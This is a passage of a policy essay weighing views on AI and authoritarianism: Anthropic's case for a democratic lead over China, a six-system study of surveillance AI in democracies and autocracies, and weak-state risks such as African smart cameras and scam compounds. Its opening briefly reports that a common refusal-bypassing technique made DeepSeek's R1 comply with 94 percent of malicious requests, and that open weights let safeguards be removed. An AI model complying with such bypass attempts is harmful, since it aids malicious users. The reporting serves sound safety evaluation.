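Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a common technique for bypassing refusals, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous requests about CBRN weapons far less often than leading American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

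The difference in the DeepSeek test is large, although labs may run tests they don't publish, and the model tested is more than a year old. But the figures measure what an outsider could do with a Chinese model, not what the Chinese government would do with it. They don't show that autocracy caused the difference either, since Chinese labs also have less money and compute. The figures are better evidence for the regime-agnostic view than for this one.

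### Nuclear weapons and countermeasures

One objection to Amodei's account of the international danger is that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror armed with AI. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

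The other objection is that defences will improve along with attacks, as drones fight drones and security teams fix software. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences, so the outcome depends on who has it. This is a good reason for democracies to have powerful AI, but a weaker reason to deny it to others, because parity might be stable if equals can defend against each other. His argument for a lead also depends on his claim that the leader's advantage will keep growing.

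### Commercial interest and the Chinese response

Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says the company's May paper aims to make Anthropic look technologically superior, weaken its competitors and gain sales abroad. The newspaper points out that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's. It also calls the paper "inexplicably ill-timed", since Anthropic could have supported dialogue instead. ThePrint noted that the paper came out while President Donald Trump was in China to meet President Xi Jinping.

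Other American companies have given the same warning while selling to the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the software companies Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and each won lucrative defence contracts.

Amodei acknowledges that it is awkward for him to rank AI companies, and says he focuses on China because it combines AI, autocracy and surveillance, not out of hostility. His record is mixed evidence about his motives, because chip controls hurt his competitors but the limits on surveillance and weapons cost his company government business. A commercial motive is a reason to check his claims independently, and outsiders can check chip production and refusal rates more easily than predictions about 2028.

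Chinese officials mostly respond to the policy proposals rather than the charge of repression. In another essay in September, Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow itself down, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Foreign Ministry replied that countries should develop AI together and avoid fear-mongering, confrontation and cutthroat competition (*China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026). This matches earlier official statements, such as Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 call for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

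Liu Shaoshan, a director at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, gave a fuller reply. According to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), he thinks Amodei has mixed AI safety with national security, industrial competition and commercial interests. He suspects that the call for restrictions is a response to competition from freely available Chinese models, and he favours governance that keeps humans in control of AI development. None of these replies addresses Amodei's central claim about China, that AI could make repression there permanent. Chinese scholars and newspapers have little freedom to discuss that claim, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

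Not all Chinese readers were hostile. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the influential WeChat account AI Era published a faithful summary of the January essay the day after it appeared, calling Amodei "gentle and elegant".

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Amodei admits that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposes slowing autocracies by withholding chips, which would give democracies a few years to devote to safety. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate AI.

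Democracies might not use a lead this way, because a lead over China does not slow the race between American companies. Amodei wants industry standards and regulation to handle that race, but he says American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts the basic assumption. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors makes the outcome worse under some conditions and better under others. He also warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. For example, governments might one day use features built into chips to verify an agreement, but this would be harder if China had stopped using American chips. *AI and nationalism are a deadly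 combination* describes a related problem, the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, so the other arms itself in response.

Ding's other main disagreement is with Anthropic's view that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found they took far longer to spread. Electricity, for instance, took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is slow to adopt technology, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

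If Ding is right, a sudden Chinese conquest is less likely, but a lead of 12 to 24 months also matters less. But AI research may not follow the historical pattern. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research makes fast progress at the frontier more plausible than it was when Ding wrote in May. Surveillance could also spread faster than electricity did, because a police force that already has cameras and databases may need only new software.

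### Two separate claims

The case for a democratic lead rests on the claims that autocracies would use powerful AI in worse ways at home than democracies would, and that democracies should keep them from having it. Ding accepts much of the first claim because he considers AI surveillance a real concern, but he calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. Zvi Mowshowitz supports chip controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial approach to China is unlikely to end well.

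The second claim holds only if denial works for long enough. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening controls. Anthropic attributes the narrowing to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Both could be right, because nobody knows how small the gap would be without controls. The newer restrictions may work better. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes telecom expert Xiang Ligang as saying the gap "could persist for quite some time".

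Denying China chips also has a drawback that grows with time. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, so selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. That reply is strongest if powerful AI arrives within a few years. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding thinks possible, China may have its own chips by then and the United States will have lost its leverage.

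Even successful chip controls might not prevent much current repression. Tao cites another Chinese analyst, Chen Jing, who says chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models. Police in Xinjiang detain people on the basis of simple rules that don't require frontier AI. The controls could still limit or delay the surveillance Amodei fears most, in which AI interprets billions of conversations, because that would take enormous computing power.

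Besides denial, a pause in frontier AI development could keep powerful AI from an autocracy. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Amodei supported a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China. Such a pause would keep powerful AI from the CCP without giving it to Washington, but it would leave China's existing cameras, databases and police in place.

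## The view that authoritarian uses of AI appear under every regime

Democracies also have camera networks and linked databases, and some researchers conclude that regime type is a poor guide to the danger. They classify what officials do with a system rather than how the country chooses its rulers. If police use cameras to find people who went to a protest, these researchers count it as the same practice in Moscow and in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They then treat regime type as one possible explanation of how often the practice occurs and how it ends.

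An authoritarian practice is an act that represses people or escapes accountability. The concept covers local police forces and private companies, which a national regime label leaves out, and analysts don't have to start again whenever V-Dem reclassifies a country. The political scientist Marlies Glasius set out this perspective in 2018, and Sania and colleagues apply it to AI. They drew six characteristics of authoritarianism from earlier research, much of it on dictatorships.

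| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other forms of compulsion, such as intimidation |
| Accountability erosion | Someone removes or weakens oversight |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist, but nobody seriously enforces them |
| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including through invasive surveillance |
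| Anticipatory repression | Officials coerce or harass people before they have done anything |
| Boundary control | Officials sort people into categories that cost some of them, especially minorities, their rights |

Sania and colleagues acknowledge that their list isn't exclusive to autocracies, and give colonial population registries as an example. Some items on the list also occur in ordinary government. Any country with an effective police force, for example, has a good deal of coercive capacity.

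The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarianism to vary greatly between regimes. To test this, they followed six AI systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. Their sources include leaked screenshots, procurement notices, technical audits and reports by journalists and human rights groups.

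### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, a private company in Atlanta, makes roadside cameras that photograph every passing car. It stores each car's licence plate, colour and make, along with the time and place, in a database that police can search. The company has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). Businesses and homeowners' associations also buy the cameras and own the data they collect. Sania and colleagues found that these customers receive no legal or ethical training. The network connects to police databases, some of which are often wrong or out of date.

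The best evidence of misuse comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. It obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies together ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including at least 38 by the Tulsa police. A few of these searches concerned threats against the protesters, and others may have concerned real crimes, but in most cases the officers named no offence.

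A Texas official searched for a woman and entered the note "had an abortion, search for female". EFF found that one such search reached 83,345 cameras across most of the country. More than 80 agencies used stereotypes or slurs for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Mistakes also cause harm. In Los Angeles, an official audit found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

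Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search. About 20 percent of the reasons that EFF reviewed were vague words such as "investigation", which is why Sania and colleagues call this safeguard symbolic. The requirement did little to prevent bad searches, but it left written evidence that EFF obtained through public records requests. In threat-model terms, it failed as a constraint but worked as a means of detection, though only after the searches had happened.

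### Face-recognition vans in Britain

British police park vans in public places and use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Thirteen forces had the vans when Sania and colleagues did their research, and the government has since paid to triple the number of vans in England and Wales.

The documented harm is mainly from false positives, where a detection system flags innocent people as threats. An early trial at the 2017 Champions League final wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals, according to a BBC report that Sania and colleagues cite. In another case, police arrested the wrong man after a false match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

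The technology also finds people the police have good reason to look for. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police mounted the cameras on street furniture instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before, but comparing two years can't show that the cameras caused the fall.

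Oversight of police facial recognition in Britain has been weak. University of Essex researchers who studied the London trials found that operators had wide freedom to decide when using the cameras was proportionate, and that procedures differed between deployments. In November 2026, after Britain had already expanded the system, the government admitted that the rules were a "patchwork" and promised a specific law, which it is still writing, as well as independent tests for bias and a new watchdog. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

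### SlimmeCheck in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck to flag benefit applications that might be fraudulent. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each piece of information contributed to a result. In tests before the pilot, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship and those with non-Western nationalities.

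Sania and colleagues found more public information about SlimmeCheck than about any of the other five systems. The city worked with outside evaluators and disclosed the results of its pilot. After several bias audits, officials scrapped the system, citing data showing it performed worse than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems that its owner has formally dismantled.

### Lavender in Gaza

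The Israeli military's Unit 8200 developed Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza and recommend them as targets. The system used positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with known examples, in this case presumably known militants, and looks for similar people among those whose status is unknown. Its signals included changing phones and addresses every few months, which civilians also do during a war. Its error rate was about 10 percent. Sania and colleagues argue that this error rate, loose definitions of a target and links to other military systems together made it easier to use lethal force.

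The Israeli military says that analysts check whether each target meets the criteria in international law and the military's own directives. But investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. Lavender is the only one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues connect to deaths. The military has reportedly stopped using it, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this.

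### Two systems in autocracies

Xinjiang's police platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), belongs to the regional Public Security Bureau. Besides the medical, location and phone data described earlier, it connects to sources unrelated to policing, such as a database of second-hand cars. Officials can report a resident for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Some of the cameras that feed it have software for recognising Uyghurs by their appearance. The indicators of criminality include changes in facial expression and skin pores. The authorities use the platform to send people to detention and re-education camps. They have not disclosed the results of its pilot, and outsiders know little about any oversight.

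Moscow introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system in the metro, as a faster way for passengers to pay. The system draws on passport records and other government databases, and its developers trained it partly on data from a doxxing app, which exposes people's private information. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they had no protest planned. A Russian law from 2022 restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the police and the intelligence services.

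### Which characteristics appear where

Sania and colleagues did not find the clear differences between regimes that they had expected. Four of the systems, including Flock and the Xinjiang platform, had a public safety justification. Amsterdam and Moscow both disclosed their pilot results. The same problems recurred, such as police using data that people had given to other parts of government, gaps in the law, and users who ignored the rules. The researchers concluded that regime class is "insufficient for understanding authoritarian risks".

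The following table shows the systems in which they recorded features that support each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Flock (US) | Vans (UK) | SlimmeCheck (Netherlands) | Lavender (Israel) | IJOP (China) | Sfera (Russia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability erosion | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Symbolic safeguards | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
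| Information control | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipatory repression | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary control | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The table supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. Information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the two autocracies. Symbolic safeguards appear only in two democracies, perhaps because a government that expects no scrutiny has less need for them. SlimmeCheck, from the country with the highest democracy classification of the six, has only one entry.

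Six systems are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the entries are debatable. The definition of information control includes invasive surveillance, so the American searches for protesters could well belong there. The blank for IJOP under accountability erosion is odder. It probably reflects the lack of information about oversight in Xinjiang, but it also shows a weakness in the method. A country that never had independent oversight of its police has none to erode, so its system looks better on this measure than one in a country where a real check has weakened.

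Differences in secrecy also complicate the comparison. Sania and colleagues note that investigators have published more technical detail about IJOP than about Flock, and they suspect that such gaps reflect differences in accountability. The detail about IJOP came largely from Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered a police app that connects to the platform, rather than from greater openness by the Chinese authorities.

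### Centralised and fragmented systems

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if the executive has real control over it and it connects many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six systems. In such systems, few people can veto a decision, and the executive may control the supervisors too.

Flock is the most fragmented. The company, the police and thousands of other customers each control part of it, so it is unclear who is responsible when someone misuses the data. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies, including those that enforce immigration law, get around state limits. Sania and colleagues argue that a fragmented network is harder to dismantle because nobody has the authority to shut it all down. If they are right, the usual concern about concentrated power leaves out a danger especially relevant to democracies, which tend to divide power among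 many agencies and companies.

Flock's experience in 2026 supports only part of this argument. The campaign group Secure Justice counted more than 90 cities and counties that ended their contracts in August alone, and TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* puts the total since 2021 at 214. Florida banned licence-plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock. Prosecutors in Texas indicted one police officer on 100 felony charges for misusing the data.

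Flock Safety responded with new tools for detecting abusive searches and advised police to keep data for 7 days instead of 30, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). The study had described the company as still expanding and unable to detect abuse by its users.

Fragmentation made these exits easier because each city could leave without waiting for a national decision, an option a district in Xinjiang doesn't have. But the system as a whole may still be very hard to abolish. A city that leaves doesn't stop its neighbours from photographing its residents' cars, and 214 places are a small share of the network. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some cities have also switched to competitors that privacy experts consider no better.

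### A wider collection of cases

The British charity Privacy International has gathered examples from many more countries. Its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, covers face recognition, spyware, phone data extraction, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. The report concludes that democratic and authoritarian governments alike use these technologies in ways that erode human rights.

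Privacy International defines a use as authoritarian if it systematically undermines democratic principles, erodes the rule of law, exerts significant social and political control, or makes the surveillance of people and their communities seem normal. The charity says that this goes beyond unlawful use, so a government can follow its own laws and still meet the definition. That is sensible where the ruler writes the law. But making surveillance seem normal is much easier than producing the other three results, and almost any permanent police camera might qualify.

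Two of the cases come from *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, a summary the charity wrote for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. In one, the US State Department vets the social media of student visa applicants. This may be entirely legal, since governments have wide discretion over whom they admit, but applicants who expect officials to read their posts have a reason not to criticise the United States. They also can't vote there, so elections give them little protection.

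The other case is the monitoring of protesters and government critics on social media in Colombia, Britain and Mexico. V-Dem classifies Mexico as narrowly autocratic, so this practice appears in both democracies and autocracies. Privacy International campaigns against such surveillance and searched for examples of it. Its collection is good evidence that the practices are widespread, but it can't be used to determine whether they are equally common under different regimes.

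### What shared features prove

The six-system study has a similar limit. The researchers chose only systems that involved surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough material available in English, so they were guaranteed to find such uses in every country they covered. To compare regimes, researchers would need a broader sample of government AI from each country, including projects that a court or city council stopped before launch, because democratic checks would be most visible in those projects.

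Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable authoritarianism, and left features that might prevent it, such as independent courts, for later research. Two countries could therefore have identical entries in the table even if judges in only one of them regularly ordered the police to delete data. Sania and colleagues caution against generalising from six cases that differ so much in scale and purpose.

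They also did not compare how severe the harms were. Boundary control covers both SlimmeCheck, whose developers discovered an unwanted bias in testing, and IJOP, whose operators deliberately target an ethnic group. SlimmeCheck led to wrongly flagged welfare applications and was cancelled, while IJOP led to mass detention. The shared label omits these differences in intent and harm, which are the most important facts about both systems.

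Lavender, the deadliest of the six systems, belongs to a democracy, so ranking them by severity would not simply restore the view that autocracies are the main danger. It targeted people in Gaza, who have no vote in Israel, and the military used it in a war, when courts and legislatures tend to defer to commanders. Democratic institutions mainly protect the people who can use them. Tilly's observation about stigmatised minorities and the American searches for Romani people suggest the same.

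The shared features show that a threat model can't exclude a government just because it holds fair elections. They also give buyers specific things to check before signing a contract, such as whether the police will gain access to welfare or passport records, or whether anyone will review officers' reasons for their searches. These checks are useful under any regime that permits them, but they do little to show how likely abuse is, how soon anyone would discover it, or whether the victims could end it.

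What has happened to the six systems is better evidence on that last point, although it is still thin. The one formal cancellation was in the Netherlands, the only one of the six countries that V-Dem now classes as a liberal democracy. In the United States, hundreds of local governments have withdrawn from a network that is still very large, while Britain is adding more vans as well as more rules. Sania and colleagues found the Chinese and Russian systems still expanding, with no sign of retreat.

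SlimmeCheck was also the easiest to give up, since it was a pilot in one city and performed badly. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments set performance limits before a pilot begins, so that officials can cancel a failing system without losing face. Amsterdam's experience supports this advice for systems that are meant to be fair and accurate. The advice would help much less in Xinjiang, where the authorities deliberately built discrimination into the system and a bias audit would only show that it works as they intended.

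## The view that weak states pose a different danger

The governments in the six-system comparison could all operate the technology they had built or bought, but many other governments can't. People who worry most about weak states argue that low state capacity changes the threat more than regime type does, because someone else on a weak state's territory is often more capable of misusing AI than the state is, and the state can't stop them.

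Analysts modeling threats in China or the United States can assume that the government controls its own police systems. In a weak state, a foreign supplier may understand the police's cameras better than the police do, and a militia may rule the district where criminals use AI. Fair elections don't solve either problem, so both low-capacity states in the earlier table of regimes and capacity, democratic Jamaica and undemocratic Sudan, would be exposed to them.

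Low capacity could add to the danger in four ways.

- Governments import systems that they cannot audit or maintain.
- Armed groups and criminals operate under official protection.
- State tools and data leak, or officials sell them.
- Defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks are missing.

### Imported cameras in eleven African countries

Much of the evidence on imports comes from *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network published in March 2026. The study covers cameras that recognise faces or number plates and send the results to a police command centre. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the study's figures for each country.

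| Country | Known spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | Not specified |
| Algeria | Not specified | 5,000 |
| Rwanda | Not specified | 849 |

These amounts add up to about $1.9 billion, although press reports give totals of $2 billion or $2.1 billion. The real figure is certainly higher, according to the study's press release, reprinted in Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*. Surveillance spending is often secret, and the public accounts were incomplete even for the nine countries with figures. Spending per camera ranges from about $10,000 in Egypt to more than $300,000 in Senegal and Mozambique, so the contracts probably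 cover very different things.

Chinese companies supplied most of the equipment. South Korea and Russia each supplied three of the countries, the United Arab Emirates supplied two, and six other countries, including the United States and Israel, supplied one each. Chinese banks financed most of the purchases with soft loans, which have easier terms than commercial ones. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million loan from the state-owned China Eximbank, which the borrower might have to spend on Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or another Chinese company, ZTE, builds and services.

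In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi explained that the loans make the systems affordable at first but leave the buyer dependent on the supplier for maintenance, management and upgrades. He added that parliaments rarely know how the systems work or who can see the data. Suppliers outside China can create the same dependence, as with Russian-made surveillance software in Georgia.

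A government can refuse such a package, though perhaps not permanently. The Institute of Development Studies found in an earlier study of five countries that only Malawi had turned down the Chinese offer. *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the country's communications regulator was recommending AI cameras across the city of Blantyre.

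None of the eleven countries has a legal framework that balances surveillance against human rights, and none assessed the risks to human rights before installing the cameras. The study recommends laws that require a warrant and oversight bodies independent of the government and the police. But Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University warns in CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) that new laws could be dangerous too, because governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance.

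The governments said the cameras would reduce crime and terrorism. After the cameras had been in use for five to ten years, the researchers found no compelling evidence that they had reduced either, and court records showed few convictions that relied on the footage.

 

That does not prove that the cameras are ineffective. Tony Roberts, the other co-editor, said that no country had made any visible effort to measure their effect, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command. The authors belong to a network of digital rights activists, analysts and academics, so an independent study with access to police data would be a useful check.

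### The cameras in Abuja

Nigeria's place at the top of the IDS table may be a poor measure of how much its police can see. In 2010 the government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a national security communications system, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese loans. China Eximbank lent $399.5 million of this at 2.5 percent interest over 20 years. The $470 million in the table apparently comes from this contract.

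ICIR, a Nigerian centre for investigative journalism, reported that the system's cameras in the capital, Abuja, had never worked, and that vandals had taken the batteries, cables and solar panels. In October 2025, the House of Representatives decided to investigate why Nigeria was still repaying the loan for a system that did not work, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025). The newspaper Vanguard reported that lawmakers at a 2026 hearing demanded documents showing which government agencies had taken over the equipment.

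If the lawmakers are right, the largest known purchase in the study produced very little surveillance. An analyst who used spending to estimate repressive power would rank Nigeria first among the eleven countries, even though the main harm in Abuja may have been the debt. The IDS count of 10,000 cameras doesn't resolve whether the lawmakers are right, because it doesn't show how many work.

### Mauritius and Uganda

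Mauritius is one of the more democratic buyers. In *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, Roukaya Kasenally notes the country's reputation as a "shining example of democracy in Africa" but finds many warning signs in its camera project. The government will use public funds to pay for the project through another China Eximbank loan. Uganda, an electoral autocracy, spent less than half as much as Mauritius and has more cameras.

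Regime type made little visible difference when the two governments bought Chinese systems. Neither assessed the risks to human rights, and neither had an adequate law. The difference appeared later. In Uganda, Wakabi says, the authorities use face recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after a protest has ended. According to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security agencies spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine's movement. Huawei denied wrongdoing.

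Mauritius changed its government in the November 2024 election, weeks after someone leaked recordings of phone calls by politicians, journalists and diplomats. International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the new prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, told parliament that his predecessors had run a mass surveillance system and that he had halted it. He also accused members of the outgoing government of shredding hard drives and wiping servers, according to the newsletter CybAfrique.

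This is a limited example of recovery through an election. Ramgoolam had a political interest in blaming his predecessors. He put the cost of the system at $110 million, about a quarter of what Mauritius spent on smart cameras. There is no evidence that he switched the cameras off. Mauritius also has a more capable state than Uganda, so the comparison can't separate the effect of democracy from that of state capacity.

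Kenya complicates this pattern. It is an electoral democracy, but the authorities monitored activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests, and unidentified people later abducted several of them. According to African Arguments, Amnesty International linked the crackdown to at least 128 deaths and more than 83 enforced disappearances.

Wakabi's organisation, CIPESA, gives regime type more weight than the weak-state view does. Its 2025 report, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*, draws on interviews and earlier research in 14 countries and calls the political environment a crucial determinant of how AI develops. CIPESA expects better results in strong democracies such as Ghana and Namibia. It also finds that economic development determines how well a country can build and adopt AI. On this account, regime type affects what a government does with whatever AI its capacity allows it to use.

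### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

The main case of AI misuse from weakly governed territory is online fraud. Criminal syndicates, mostly of Chinese origin, run compounds in the borderlands of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia from which workers defraud people around the world. Recruiters lure many of the workers with fake job offers, and armed guards keep them inside. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations crime research institute, estimates that at least 300,000 people are involved.

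*An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, a threat assessment published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in July 2026, estimates that scams cost people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026). The gangs behind the scams share specialised services for laundering money, trafficking people and harvesting data, so a new scam compound doesn't have to build its own.

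Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) describes how the scammers use AI to write convincing messages, disguise their faces and voices during live calls, and translate, so that one operation can target victims in many languages. Satellite links let them work from remote places, and none of this requires a government's resources.

The gangs need the territory for protection. UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region. In Myanmar, some protectors have their own armies. *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026) reports that when the Karen National Liberation Army, an ethnic armed group, retook land from a rival militia, it found about 3,000 people working in a scam compound behind razor wire. In Shan State, in the north of the country, drug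 laboratories and a scam centre less than 800 metres apart had the same protectors, according to AsiaNews' *Booming drug trafficking and scam centres in Southeast Asia* (2026).

Raids have moved the industry more than they have reduced it. Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said the authorities had destroyed large centres but "none of the operations stopped". Some gangs moved into villas, where the Cambodian police find them less easily. Others left for Timor-Leste, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC calls this search for places with weak governance and regulation "jurisdiction shopping".

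The moves support the weak-state view, since Timor-Leste holds competitive elections and Laos doesn't. But weakness is only part of the explanation. Cambodia's government was strong enough to have its main opposition party dissolved in 2017, so it doesn't obviously lack the power to close a guarded compound. Officials who profit from a compound have a reason to leave it alone, and in an autocracy few journalists or judges can safely expose them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to act, as Hanson and Sigman warned. Regime type may explain the protection of compounds in Cambodia just as well as low capacity does.

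For a threat model, the compounds mainly change where to look for constraints. If the local police won't act, the victim's bank, the social media platform, the satellite provider and the company whose AI the scammers use can still stop a scam. Governments have begun to work this way. In December 2025, nearly 60 countries launched a Global Partnership Against Online Scams in Bangkok with Meta and TikTok, according to UN News (2026).

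### How much of the loss comes from AI

UNODC's figure of $88 billion covers all scams, and press accounts of the assessment give no share for AI, so it isn't an estimate of losses from AI misuse. The growth in losses doesn't reveal AI's share either. UNODC (2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, but only for victims in East and Southeast Asia, so part of the increase comes from counting more countries. The 600 percent rise in deepfakes in the same report measures online mentions of them, not money lost.

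The industry's hiring suggests that AI still assists people more than it replaces them. Koroleva (2026) notes in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* that advertisements linked to the compounds have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages. If translation software and deepfakes could run a whole scam, the gangs would have little reason to recruit these workers. That may change, because UNODC expects the gangs to adopt AI agents that find victims, deceive them and launder the proceeds with less human help.

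AI agents could weaken the link between scams and weak states. A gang needs a protected compound largely because it has to house and guard thousands of workers. If agents did that work, a few people could run the same fraud from an apartment in a well-governed city. Far fewer people would be trafficked, but the police would also have fewer sites to raid.

### Leaks and missing defences

There is less evidence that weak states lose control of their own surveillance tools. The leaked phone calls in Mauritius show that recordings can get out, but Mauritius is among the better-governed countries in Africa. Zimbabwe may have given data away by contract. In 2018 it began a face-recognition project with the Chinese company CloudWalk, and rights groups warned that Zimbabweans' faces could be used to train products sold elsewhere. Neither case involves criminals taking over a government's system.

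The potential loss is growing, however. African Arguments cites a 2025 finding that 49 African countries had at least one biometric system. People can't replace stolen biometric data the way they can change a stolen password, and scam networks already trade in personal data. Powerful AI would increase the potential loss further. Cassava Technologies is investing $720 million in computing hubs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Amodei worries that a government might seize such a data centre, but where the state is weak, an armed group or a bribed employee might gain access before the government does.

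Weak states also have fewer defences against other people's AI. CIPESA found that data protection authorities in the 14 countries it studied were short of money and staff and often lacked the expertise to audit complex AI systems. Nigeria required people to link their SIM cards to their national identity numbers, partly to help police trace criminals, but the authorities still struggle to track the phones that kidnappers use. A government with these difficulties would probably be slow to notice an AI agent inside its tax or banking systems.

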